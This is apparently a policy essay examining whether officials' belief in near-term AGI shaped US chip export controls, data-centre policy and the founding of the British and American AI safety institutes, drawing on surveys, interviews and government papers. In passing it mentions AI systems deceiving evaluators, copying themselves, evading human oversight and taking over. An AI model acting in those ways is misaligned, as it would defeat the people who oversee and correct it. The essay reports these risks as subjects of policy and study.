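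In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), officials justified the rule by saying that China was already using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. The rule mentions AI as one use of such computers. The only date it gives is 2030, China's stated target for leading the world in AI, which is an industrial goal rather than a forecast of AGI.

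The controls also had precedents, which leaves less for belief in AGI to explain. The bureau noted that it had restricted four Chinese organisations in 2015 over supercomputers it believed were being used for nuclear explosive work. It added five more in 2019, during Trump's first term, and another seven in 2021. Sullivan credited the first Trump administration with pioneering this kind of "choke point" restriction when it acted to keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, according to The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China*. Axios' *Biden ratchets up AI chip war with China* (2024) also describes Biden as tightening controls that Trump had begun.

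The main change in 2022 was that the controls covered a whole country instead of a list of suspect buyers. To explain this, the bureau cited China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces and so makes it hard for an exporter to know where a chip will end up. A country-wide rule avoids that problem whether or not AGI is near.

Buchanan put more emphasis on AI than the rule does. He said that he, Chhabra, Chris McGuire and others had been thinking about how important AI was in competition with China and how important computing power was for AI. They saw that America and its partners controlled much of the supply of computing power. Buchanan had argued that computing power was central to AI before he joined the government, so ChatGPT was not what persuaded him. But when Allen asked about frontier models, Buchanan replied that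 the evidence of Chinese military use was indisputable and "that's kind of all you need, I think".

Someone can believe that computing power will decide who leads in AI without expecting AGI by a particular date. Neither Buchanan nor Sullivan has said that, when the controls were written, he expected AGI within five years. Even if Buchanan already held the view he gave in March 2025, that forecast allowed for AGI as late as January 2029.

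Timelines matter more for how strict such controls should be and how long they should last. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Sullivan for The Cognitive Revolution, thought the controls would limit Chinese AI in the short term. He was less sure they would if AGI had not arrived by 2030, because China might by then have built its own chip industry. To apply the decision rule, suppose the controls are worth 3 a year for five years because they hold back China's armed forces (O = 15), while lost sales and a stronger Chinese chip industry do harm worth 2 a year for fifteen years (C = 30). If a lead over China would be worth another 60 if AGI arrived during those five years, an official will support the controls only when p, the probability that AGI arrives in that period, is above 0.25.

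With a military benefit of 7 a year, O would be 35 and even a complete sceptic would support the controls. Buchanan's "all you need" implies that he put O above C. *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (Brookings, February 2026) came to the opposite conclusion. It argued that strict controls may prove ineffective and would cut American suppliers off from the world's largest chip market, so the objections to relaxing them depend on superintelligence being close. The plateau in AI progress that it described has not materialised, but its point about costs does not depend on a plateau.

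### The January 2025 rule on AI chips

On 13 January 2025, a week before the end of Biden's term, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended chip licensing to most of the world. The rule, announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), exempted a group of close allies and gave most other countries a quota. Exporters could expect approval until a country reached its quota and refusal after that. The bureau continued to presume refusal for any quantity sent to China and other countries under an American arms embargo.

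Companies could also apply for a general authorisation to build data centres around the world. Those that received it had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7% in any other single country. American companies had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. The bureau also restricted exports of unpublished model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that are needed to run it. The restriction applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the main threshold in the EU's AI Act.

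The Bureau of Industry and Security gave its reasons in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Officials noted striking improvements in AI over the previous decade and wrote that these "may continue". They expected more capable models to help malicious actors build weapons of mass destruction, attack computer networks and carry out mass surveillance. They also expected large benefits for health and education, so they let trusted buyers have chips. This forecast of more capable models is much closer to the subject of AGI than anything in the 2022 rule, but officials again gave no date.

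Part of the rule made sense regardless of when AGI might arrive, because anyone who supported the 2022 controls had a reason to close the gaps in them. Companies were smuggling chips into China through other countries. Buchanan told Allen that there was little point in damming half a river, and a month later Sullivan said that the rule would counter the smuggling, which he called "serious circumvention".

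Smuggling does not fully explain the quotas and percentages, because the Bureau of Industry and Security could have demanded better security and tracking without limiting the total. Sullivan said that the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in America and closely allied countries. The operative text, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), supports his account. It required allied buyers who used the main exemption to promise not to rent the chips to companies from outside the allied group for training the most powerful models. Renting out chips that stay in an allied data centre is not smuggling, so the purpose of this condition was to control who could train such models.

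The control on weights depended even more on continued progress. The bureau exempted any closed model less powerful than the best model whose weights were public. If AI had reached a plateau, public models would eventually have caught up with the leading closed ones, and the control would have covered almost nothing. Officials must have thought the leading closed models were likely enough to stay ahead to justify the control, but models can keep improving for a long time without reaching AGI.

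Sullivan has since given a more ordinary reason for limiting computing capacity abroad. In the podcast interview, he said that America had long depended on the Middle East for oil and should not come to depend on it for computing power. When Labenz said that a data centre in Saudi Arabia might set off runaway self-improvement in AI, Sullivan agreed "very strongly" that leading training runs should not happen in the Gulf. But he then talked about removing the electricity bottleneck at home, and did not say that Labenz's scenario had been his reason for the rule.

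The timing of the 2025 rule is weaker evidence of officials' beliefs than its content, because the end of Biden's term is enough to explain why they published such an ambitious rule when they did. The bureau also allowed more time than it had in 2022, before ChatGPT, when it put its controls into force within two weeks. In 2025 it gave companies until 15 May to comply, and until January 2026 for some security requirements, so that they could study the rule and comment on it. The Trump administration announced before the May deadline that it would rescind the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025).

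### The January 2025 order on AI infrastructure

Around his last week in office, Biden also signed an executive order to speed up the construction of data centres and the power plants to supply them. Buchanan told Klein that the White House began paying close attention to electricity in late 2023, when it became clear that a shortage would hold back AI. In September 2024, senior officials met the heads of AI companies, data-centre builders and utilities to discuss the obstacles, and afterwards helped companies get permits.

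Buchanan gave different reasons for building data centres in the United States before and after he left office. In December 2024, he said that America had regretted sending chip manufacturing overseas and wanted to remain competitive. In March 2025, Klein suggested that if AI became as powerful as they both expected, it would be dangerous to have the data centres and model weights in Middle Eastern oil states. Buchanan agreed that this was basically the reason for the order. Because Klein introduced the premise about powerful AI, Buchanan's answer is weaker evidence than if he had raised it himself.

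Much of the benefit of more electricity does not depend on AI. Buchanan said that American demand had been roughly flat for 25 years and that the country now also needed more power for electric vehicles and new factories. He hoped that AI companies, which were willing to pay extra for clean energy, would bring down the cost of sources such as geothermal power. The public cost was low because companies were paying for the construction. Allen put the largest American AI providers' planned spending on data centres and energy at $300 billion for 2025. Officials who doubted AGI could therefore have backed faster permits simply because private investors wanted to build. In that case, they were responding to demand created by the investors' belief rather than acting on their own.

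Belief in a short timeline affects the scale and urgency of a government's plans. A planner who expected steady growth in demand could add power plants and transmission lines over fifteen years, while one who expected a decisive period before 2030 would want sites and permits immediately. But the investors' schedule would have put pressure on even a sceptical government to move quickly.

### Belief in AGI or rivalry with China

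The case that belief in near-term AGI drove these measures rests on who designed them and what they wanted to gain. Buchanan helped devise the 2022 controls and later expected something like AGI within about four years. AGI may have come up in the White House much earlier. *Did America just lose the AI race to China?*, an online summary of a press interview, says that Sullivan organised a Situation Room exercise in 2022 on an AI arms race with China, with the arrival of AGI as one possible outcome. The results are classified, and governments rehearse many events they think unlikely, so the exercise indicates only that officials had considered AGI.

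Buchanan's comments to Klein about the purpose of the controls are stronger evidence. He called them a "robustly good thing" that the government could do early to gain time, and wanted to use America's lead for safety and coordination, possibly including coordination with China. A lead of a few years is most valuable if the most dangerous developments happen during those years. Sullivan also said that generative AI had changed the administration's view of which technologies to restrict. On this account, officials based the 2022 legal case on military facts and tightened the controls as their expectations of AI rose. The supporter of the January 2025 rule who spoke to Time explicitly connected it to AGI, saying, "It matters a lot that the United States gets there before China."

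One argument is that rivalry with China was reason enough for the measures, whether or not officials expected AGI soon. Earlier administrations had restricted Chinese supercomputing and chipmaking, and China's military use of American chips was well documented. Buchanan said that Sullivan had set out the strategy in a speech in September 2022, which called for as large a lead as possible in computing, biotechnology and clean energy. Wanting a lead in clean energy does not depend on expecting AGI. Sullivan later compared advanced chips to jet engines and hypersonic missiles, which America had also not given to China. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that neither Biden's administration nor Trump's "fully grappled with AI trajectories beyond current capability". That criticism seems unfair given Sullivan's speech, but it is consistent with the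 absence of a plan for jobs.

Rivalry with China probably explains more of the 2022 chip controls than belief in near-term AGI does. Officials who expected AGI but saw no threat from China would have had little reason to restrict chip sales to it. The military case would probably have led officials who feared China to support similar controls even if they did not expect AGI, but they would have found the rule of January 2025 much harder to justify. To keep frontier training in allied hands, the administration was willing to limit sales to countries that were not its rivals, over the angry objections of Nvidia, which controlled more than 90% of the American AI chip industry. Concern about smuggling and dependence on foreign data centres could account for some of those limits, but the strictest make most sense if officials thought the next few generations of models might be decisive.

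## Studies and critiques of whether officials believe in near-term AGI

Belief in near-term AGI can have caused a measure only if people with influence over the measure held that belief at the time. Sullivan and Buchanan have explained at length what they expected from AI, but most of the officials and legislators who approved the measures have not. Surveys could show how common the belief was, but few surveys of officials include a question about when they expect AGI, and no known poll of national legislators or their staff does.

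### Surveys of officials

The nearest substitute is *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 111 American national-security specialists conducted between 30 April and 15 July 2026 for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Of the respondents, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, and the median length of service was ten years. A third of those with government experience had worked in the Executive Office of the President, and 17% for Congress.

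The researchers asked each person for the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of "AGI-like" systems. They report that 63% expected such systems by 2032 and 80% by 2035, with superintelligence about five years later. The typical answer therefore falls just outside the near-term window for a decision taken in mid-2026. But someone whose best guess is 2032 probably still puts the chance of AGI by 2031 well above the 15% that justified the measure in the decision rule's first numerical example.

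The respondents were not typical officials. The researchers found them through professional networks and other respondents' suggestions, and more than 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the unsafe development of superintelligence, supported the project. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may overrepresent people who consider AI an important policy issue. In the open-ended answers, respondents agreed almost unanimously that the national-security community underestimates the pace of AI, and one wrote that it "does not yet feel the AGI". If they are right, the survey overstates how many officials expect AGI soon.

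The 2026 survey may not reflect what respondents believed when the government adopted earlier measures. People who expected AGI by 2032 when surveyed may have had much longer timelines in October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted chip sales to China.

Mariami Tkeshelashvili, one of the survey's authors, has also overstated a related result. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, she called respondents "very confident" that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. Their median probability was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%.

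Surveys of elected politicians have asked about their attitudes to AI, not whether they expect AGI soon. YouGov polled British MPs for Appraise's *MP survey 2023*, published in June 2023, five months before Britain founded its AI safety institute. It found that 44% felt optimistic about AI and only 23% felt they understood its implications for citizens and society. Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do — And Not Do?* describes a later YouGov poll of more than 100 MPs, in which 67% were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content. American local policymakers surveyed in 2022 and 2023 expected more surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, and many felt unprepared to make decisions about AI, but politicians can have all of these concerns without expecting AGI soon.

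### The public and a timeline experiment

Pollsters have asked the general public when they expect AGI much more often than they have asked officials. A Future of Life Institute poll found that 49% of American adults expected "expert-level" AI within two years. Swedes were more doubtful, and *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) warns that their view of transformative AI as unlikely might lead governments to invest too little in long-term safety. Voters' expectations can influence politicians, but they are poor evidence of what politicians expect.

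The only known experiment that varies the stated timeline and measures support for action also surveyed the public rather than officials. In March 2024, political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth read no timeline. According to UC Merced's abstract of *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines generally did not increase worry about job losses or support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or retraining funds. Reading any of the three forecasts raised concern about unemployment but did not change policy preferences.

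This seems to contradict the decision rule, under which a higher p should make costly measures more attractive. But the forecasts may have barely changed p. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that shorter timelines did not meaningfully change when respondents expected job losses. Only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about job loss, perhaps because people found it more credible than claims of imminent disruption. The experiment shows that one short text rarely persuades people that AI will soon take their jobs. It is much weaker evidence of what people would support if they were persuaded. An official who hears the same forecast over months of briefings may react differently.

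### What legislators say in public

*What Washington Says About AGI*, a January 2026 LessWrong post, used one language model to research every member of Congress and another to score their public statements. The scores covered how seriously each member took AGI, how worried they were about human extinction or similar catastrophes, and how much they focused on competition with China. Roughly 20 members, or about 4% of Congress, scored as taking AGI seriously, with no obvious difference between the parties. The first model found no substantial statements about AI from another 151 members.

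The author calls the scores noisy, and the quotations support this. Representative Brett Guthrie is on the list for comparing the importance of the AI race to that of the dollar as the world's reserve currency, a comparison that doesn't mention AGI. Only four of the members quoted use the term, and none gives a year for its arrival. The quotation from Senator Rounds, whose bill led to the Pentagon's AGI committee, is about criminals using AI to create pandemics. The exercise is better evidence of how few members talk about AGI than of how many expect it.

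Hearings also suggest that a small group of officials who take near-term AGI seriously has grown. In October 2024, Colson, who runs the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, wrote in *Silicon Valley Takes Artificial General Intelligence Seriously—Washington Must Too* that policymakers had mostly dismissed AGI as marketing hype or a vague metaphor. Colson thought a Senate hearing the previous month might have changed some minds. At that hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal said AGI was no longer far off: "one to three years has been the latest prediction". Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reported that members at a later House hearing on competition with China showed an awareness of AGI that would have been unthinkable months earlier.

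If Colson was right about Washington in 2024, the 2022 chip controls and the American AI safety institute could not have depended on a general belief in AGI, though they could still have depended on the beliefs of a few officials. Even in 2026, members of Congress who discussed AI's dangers often meant something other than AGI. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) describes a House roundtable that April where fears of destruction came up alongside concerns about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots and the use of people's likenesses in pornography.

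### Did officials borrow the belief from AI companies?

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, focuses more on who benefits from officials' belief in AGI than on whether they hold it. It argued in 2025 that AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so vague and large that it takes priority over everything else. According to the institute, the promise of AGI keeps investors paying for the computing power companies need and gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" while existing AI systems harm people. The institute also argues that the American government, under both Biden and Trump, has used public investment, executive power and a refusal to regulate to push American companies ahead.

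The institute thinks that warnings about extinction have much the same effect as hype, because they make AI look all-powerful and encourage the idea that America must keep it from China. That idea has helped to justify stricter export controls. The institute also cites the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s as a warning against grand promises about AI. The Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the initiative because it hoped for new military capabilities and feared Japan. This is also evidence that rivalry can produce a large AI programme without a forecast of AGI within five years.

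Most of this critique could be correct even if AGI is close, because a company can profit from a true forecast. But it does not explain why people who take AGI seriously want such different policies. Blumenthal said at the 2024 hearing that the lesson of social media was not to trust "Big Tech", while several Republicans on the LessWrong list were concerned only with beating China. Belief in AGI can serve the industry's interests, but it can also make politicians want to restrain the industry.

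A related argument is that officials simply repeat what companies tell them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, argues in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI* that the industry needs people to think AGI is imminent to justify its valuations, and that it has fooled many people in government who lack technical expertise. Some of the national-security specialists surveyed in 2026 similarly complained that the government has too few experts of its own to check vendors' claims, which lets companies shape policy.

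Advocacy groups are another source of officials' views on AGI. In January 2026, Lord Fairfax of Cameron thanked ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, for helping him prepare a speech on the subject (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In September 2025, the Future of Life Institute helped organise a forum on AGI inside the US Capitol (Federation of American Scientists, *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk*, 2026). These groups want to restrict AI companies, so a politician who borrows a forecast from them is not repeating the companies' marketing. AI companies have also lobbied over state bills in California and New York, but influencing the terms of a bill is different from persuading legislators that AGI is near.

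Sources wholly independent of the companies can be hard to find. At the 2024 hearing, Senator Josh Hawley said the witnesses had less of a vested interest than company executives in "painting that rosy picture", though two of them were Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher. Both had good reasons to criticize the company, but much of what they knew about AGI came from working with it.

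Some believers seem to have concluded that AI was improving quickly from their own observations rather than from what chief executives told them. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist, programmed neural networks at the Fermi National Accelerator Laboratory in the 1990s and says he has followed the exponential growth of AI capabilities for decades. Buchanan also cited trends he had watched.

Whether an official acted on a belief matters more for explaining a measure than where the belief came from. An official who sincerely accepts a company's exaggerated forecast assigns a higher probability to near-term AGI and will support measures that a sceptic would reject. The belief's origin matters more for predicting what happens next, because a belief that depends on trust in a few companies could disappear if they lose credibility.

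### Marcus's objection and the capabilities of 2026

Marcus wrote his article in March 2025 in response to Klein's interview with Buchanan. He saw "almost zero chance" that AGI would arrive within two to three years, because AI still could not reliably generalise to unfamiliar cases, reason about abstractions, keep track of individuals without inventing facts, or understand complex sentences. Marcus had listed the same problems in a 2001 book, and thought it very unlikely that researchers would solve all of them at once after failing to solve any for a quarter of a century. GPT-4.5, then OpenAI's newest model, had also disappointed him.

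His deadline is not until March 2028, but developments in 2026 are strong evidence against "almost zero". According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, AI models showed in the July and August incidents that they could carry out a hack from start to finish without human help. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported in November that AI is also speeding up research and that experts now say superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how a report by the AI evaluator METR led many forecasters to reconsider their timelines. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks that AIs could take over within six to twelve months.

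Many sceptics remain, and Marcus could still be right about the date if the last few human abilities prove hard to reproduce. But his argument from the past 25 years has become much weaker, because AI contributed little to AI research for most of that time.

None of this settles what caused the policies of 2022 to 2025. Marcus wrote the article partly because he thought a false belief was already driving policy. He claimed that export controls and investment in AI infrastructure rested "almost entirely" on the assumption that AGI was near, and that Britain and the United States had founded their research centres largely on the same premise. The first claim is too strong, given the evidence of China's military use of American chips. But he is right that officials can act on a forecast whether or not it comes true. The progress of 2026 makes Buchanan's forecast look better, but it does not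 show that the forecast was decisive.

Marcus also inferred too much about which officials believed in near-term AGI. He counted Elon Musk as a believer inside the Trump administration and wrote that he imagined Musk's friend David Sacks was one too, but their friendship is weak evidence of what Sacks himself believed.

### Holding, voicing and acting on the belief

An official can believe in near-term AGI without saying so, as Buchanan may have done in December 2024, so the silence of 151 members of Congress does not prove that they doubt it. Officials can also repeat a prediction they don't believe. Blumenthal had heard the "one to three years" prediction from others, and he did not say how likely he thought it was.

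Politicians can often voice concern about AGI with few consequences for themselves. More than 125 British lawmakers have backed ControlAI's campaign for the government to recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, Fortune (2026) reported in July. ControlAI also drafted a bill to prevent the development of superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. Such private members' bills very rarely become law, as Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes, so an MP can support one without weighing the consequences of a real ban. The British government has been more cautious. In a December 2025 answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a minister said there was considerable uncertainty about AGI but that the possibility "must be taken seriously", and pointed to the AI Security Institute's work on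 gathering evidence. A government could give that answer even if it thought the probability of near-term AGI was only 5%.

Even a very low probability (p) can justify a measure when the feared harm is large. Representative Don Beyer has said that the risk of human extinction deserves attention even if the chance is one in a thousand. If a measure's costs exceed its everyday benefits by 6, an official with p at 0.001 should still support it when the benefit of averting the harm (B) is above 6,000. Beyer's support for a safety law would therefore not show that he expects AGI soon.

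Officials who expect AGI soon may still not act on that belief. Of the national-security specialists who answered both questions in the 2026 survey, 61% put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. They leaned towards caution over speed, but also said that no institution had a mechanism for acting on a warning sign that humans were losing control. In its January 2026 AI strategy, by contrast, the Pentagon judged moving too slowly to be riskier than "imperfect alignment". Its leaders may have doubted that AGI was near, or expected it soon and feared that China would build it first.

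## How the British and American AI safety institutes were founded

Britain launched its AI safety institute less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the United States announced its own in the same week. The order of events during that year helps show whether officials founded the institutes because they expected fast AI progress. If they did, that expectation must have reached them before they made the decision. It should also have left evidence that other causes would not. For example, a minister who only disliked the headlines about chatbots might fund a testing unit, but would be unlikely to ask it to test whether a model can copy itself onto another computer.

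Evidence is more useful the more likely it is under one explanation than under the others. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that officials expected fast progress. If officials who expected it would order tests of whether AI models can copy themselves 90% of the time, and other officials would do so 30% of the time, then learning of the tests should raise the reader's estimate to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. Both groups would call their country a world leader in AI, so a speech saying so shouldn't change the estimate. These percentages are invented, but the same reasoning applies to the real evidence. A sequence of events is also better at ruling out causes than at confirming them, because ministers often make up their minds in private and may later remember a conversation as more decisive than it was.

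### The £100 million taskforce

In her foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), technology secretary Michelle Donelan called the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 "a Sputnik moment for humanity", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the American government in 1957. She was describing surprise at an existing system, not predicting a future one. The foreword is also weak evidence of what ministers thought in early 2023, because she wrote it a year after ChatGPT's release to justify an institute whose mission was to "minimise surprise".

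The British government made its first large commitment in April 2023, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and his technology secretary announced a £100 million taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. In September, ministers told Parliament that the original purpose had been to "help the UK adopt the next generation of safe AI". The taskforce was also supposed to find uses for AI in public services and strengthen British AI companies and research. The technology department kept those two jobs when the safety team became an institute in November.

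Ministers could have approved the £100 million without expecting AGI, because a country that wants to use a new technology has reason to check that it works. The money also came a month before the best-documented warning Sunak received from the industry, so that warning can't have caused the taskforce, though it may have changed its purpose.

### The meeting in Downing Street

On 24 May 2023, Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. After a polite discussion of how AI could help the British economy, he surprised them by saying he wanted to talk about the risks, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). He invited them to a summit that November and got each to promise the government access to new models before release. The risks they discussed included existential threats, according to the joint statement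 in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023).

Sunak described the conversation three years later in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). He recalled the three men telling him that AI was improving faster and faster, that the speed surprised even them, and that the effects on the state, employment and security would be far-reaching. This is the clearest evidence that an expectation of fast progress reached Sunak, who had the power to act on it. But he was speaking after the institute had gained a good reputation, and neither account of the meeting includes a date for AGI.

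TIME's account also has a problem with its dates. Two people familiar with the meeting said Sunak had asked why the chief executives had signed a declaration comparing the risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, but the declaration was not published until the following week. Sunak may have known about it in advance, or the two sources may have merged separate conversations. If he did raise the risks on 24 May, publicity around the declaration can't have prompted him, but an earlier open letter could have. In March, more than 1,800 people, including Elon Musk, had called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful models, and the press had covered the letter widely.

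### What Hogarth and Clifford said about timing

In June, the government chose the technology investor Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce. Two months earlier, he had published an essay in the Financial Times urging companies to slow the race towards AGI and accept government oversight, as summarised in Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023). The full text, reproduced in Today in the Markets' *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, begins with a dinner in February at which Hogarth asked a prominent AI researcher how far away AGI was, and the researcher replied, "It's possible from now onwards."

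Hogarth did not adopt that forecast. He wrote that estimates ranged from a decade to half a century or more, and that it was "exceptionally difficult to predict exactly when we will get there". But he thought AGI might be near enough to justify drastic measures. He signed the letter calling for a pause and suggested confining all attempts to build "God-like AI" to a single highly secure facility and making them illegal everywhere else.

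Hogarth's views can't explain the creation of the taskforce or the promise of early access, because both came before his appointment. They are better evidence about the people who appointed him. A government that mainly wanted help putting chatbots into hospitals could have found a less alarmed chair. He did have other qualifications, having invested in more than 50 AI start-ups, including Anthropic, and co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* also presented safety research as a way of "seizing the extraordinary opportunities" of the technology. Still, ministers knew what he had written, and they let him report directly to Sunak and the technology secretary.

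Matt Clifford, who advised Sunak on the taskforce, said in a television interview on 5 June that models expected within two years could help people carry out biological or cyber attacks that "kill many humans", according to The Irish Times' *Sunak's AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023). He distinguished this from the arrival of machines more intelligent than people, for which he put a two-year estimate at the "bullish end of the spectrum". Newspapers reported the first remark as a prediction that AI could kill many people by 2025. Clifford later said such headlines did not reflect his views, according to IET's *AI advances could put human lives at risk, Prime Minister's adviser warns*.

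Shortly before the summit, Clifford wrote in PoliticsHome's *Britain can become a leader in AI safety* that it was a mistake to see ChatGPT as a watershed rather than "a point on an exponential curve". He wrote that GPT-4 had taken 100 million times more computing power than a leading image-recognition model of a decade earlier, and that he had heard the next generation, due in 2024, would involve another hundredfold increase in investment. Donelan's foreword suggests that one product shocked the government, but Clifford's article suggests that the government was following a trend, which fits better with its creation of a body to test models that did not yet exist.

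Henry de Zoete, Sunak's AI adviser, led the government's approach to AI, including the summit and the creation of the institute, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*.

### The forecasts in the official papers

In the last week of October, the UK government published its own analysis of the risks, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023). The Government Office for Science had consulted more than 50 experts between April and September, so the work began before Hogarth's appointment. The paper reported that the experts' estimates for a first AGI ranged "from 2025 to 2070 to never". Several people at leading AI companies thought some form of AGI was possible within five to ten years. Surveys from 2011 to 2022 had given dates between 2040 and 2068 for a 50% chance of human-level AI.

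Officials were suspicious of predictions that AGI was imminent. They noted that many people who made these predictions had a commercial interest in the models, and that outside experts usually could not inspect those models. They also thought a focus on AGI "may not be productive", because a model could be dangerous while still performing worse than people at many tasks.

The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a longer discussion paper, covers much the same range of views. It reports that several leading companies thought they might succeed this decade in building systems better than human experts at most economically valuable work. In some surveys of AI researchers, the median respondent gave human-level AI a chance of more than 10% by 2035, but "many, if not most, other researchers" did not expect it within twenty years. The paper's reviewers, whose own views varied widely, included Paul Christiano,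 who worries about AI takeover, and Arvind Narayanan, a well-known critic of AI hype.

The Government Office for Science also wrote five scenarios for 2030, to help officials check whether a policy would hold up in different futures:

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable advanced AI | Open-source developers have combined models into highly autonomous agents | Attacks and accidents that cross borders |
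| AI disrupts the workforce | Narrow systems automate much of IT, accounting and transport | Unemployment and a public backlash |
| AI "Wild West" | Many moderately capable systems come from many countries | Fraud and misuse too widespread to police |
| Advanced AI on a knife edge | A large company has a system that seems to be AGI | Evaluators can't tell whether it is deceiving them |
| AI disappoints | Models are only slightly better than in 2023 | Weak productivity as investors move to fusion and quantum computing |

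AGI arrives in only one of the five scenarios. That share is not an estimate of its likelihood, because officials wrote that the scenarios were not predictions and deliberately left out any that were mostly benign. A separate paper, which drew on intelligence assessments, covered only the period up to 2025, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*.

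Together, the papers treat near-term AGI as a serious possibility but not the most likely outcome. As with the Pentagon's committee on AGI, even a low probability was enough to justify a measure this cheap. The £100 million was 0.5% of the £20 billion the government planned to spend on research and development the following year.

Sunak used a similar argument when he announced the institute on 26 October. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) compared AI's likely effects to those of the industrial revolution, which makes him a believer in transformative AI, but he gave no date. He described losing control of a superintelligence as the most unlikely of the dangers, said people should not be "losing sleep over right now", and noted that some experts thought it would never happen. He argued for acting because the consequences would be incredibly serious and the developers themselves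 were warning about them, an argument that relies on a large B and works even if p is small.

### Bletchley and the launch

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI "poses significant risks", as the UK government later reported. On the first day, the taskforce demonstrated some of those risks to the delegates.

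Discussions at the summit were more cautious about AGI than the newspaper coverage might suggest. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) records, in its summary of the session on loss of control, that current models posed no existential risk and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system able to escape human oversight. Participants considered the companies' safety policies more urgent and wanted them "in months, not years".

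The institute opened on the second day of the summit. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, said its tests should be ready in time for the next generation of models "before they are deployed next year". This was his nearest and most definite forecast, and it concerned better models, not AGI. The government also promised to fund the institute at its 2024–25 level until the end of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money. A permanent body would suit ministers who expected AGI soon and thought that governments would need to test such systems for years afterwards, though ministers who expected a single crisis around 2027 might have preferred a temporary emergency unit.

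### The American institute

President Joe Biden's officials began with voluntary promises from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. In July 2023, two months after Sunak had obtained his own promise of access, the companies told the White House that their own staff and outside experts would test their AI systems before release. The promises that concerned particular models covered only models more powerful than the best then available, so the White House was asking for precautions against future systems.

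Biden signed executive order 14110 on 30 October. He used an old defence-production law to make companies report the training of any model that took more than 10^26 operations, and share the results of their safety tests. Some chief executives told Buchanan that meeting this requirement had taken one day of an employee's work. Biden also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, to write guidelines for testing such models. Much of the order dealt with other subjects, including civil rights, workers, privacy and visas for AI specialists. Biden justified the order partly by how fast AI's capabilities were advancing, but did not mention AGI.

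The reporting threshold is the best evidence in the order of what officials forecast. Biden's officials set it beyond any model known at the time, a hundred times higher than the figure of about 10^24 operations that Hogarth's essay gives for the largest model of 2022. If progress had stopped, the rule would have applied to nobody. The order's definition of a risky model also covers the ability to evade human control through deception, which few models had shown in 2023. Officials must have expected larger and more capable models, but computing power could increase a hundredfold within a few years without producing AGI.

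The White House announced an institute inside NIST two days after the order, while ministers were meeting at Bletchley, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*. The order itself had not created one. Sunak said that he and Vice President Kamala Harris had decided together to create the two institutes. The timing suggests that the summit and the British example influenced when the Americans acted and what they called the new body. Belief in fast progress may therefore have affected the American institute indirectly, through the British government. Buchanan's account of his time in the White House suggests that officials in Washington probably held the belief too.

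### The scale of the two institutes

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Home | Technology department, from a taskforce that reported to the prime minister | NIST |
| Early funding | £100 million (about $127 million) | About a tenth of the British amount |
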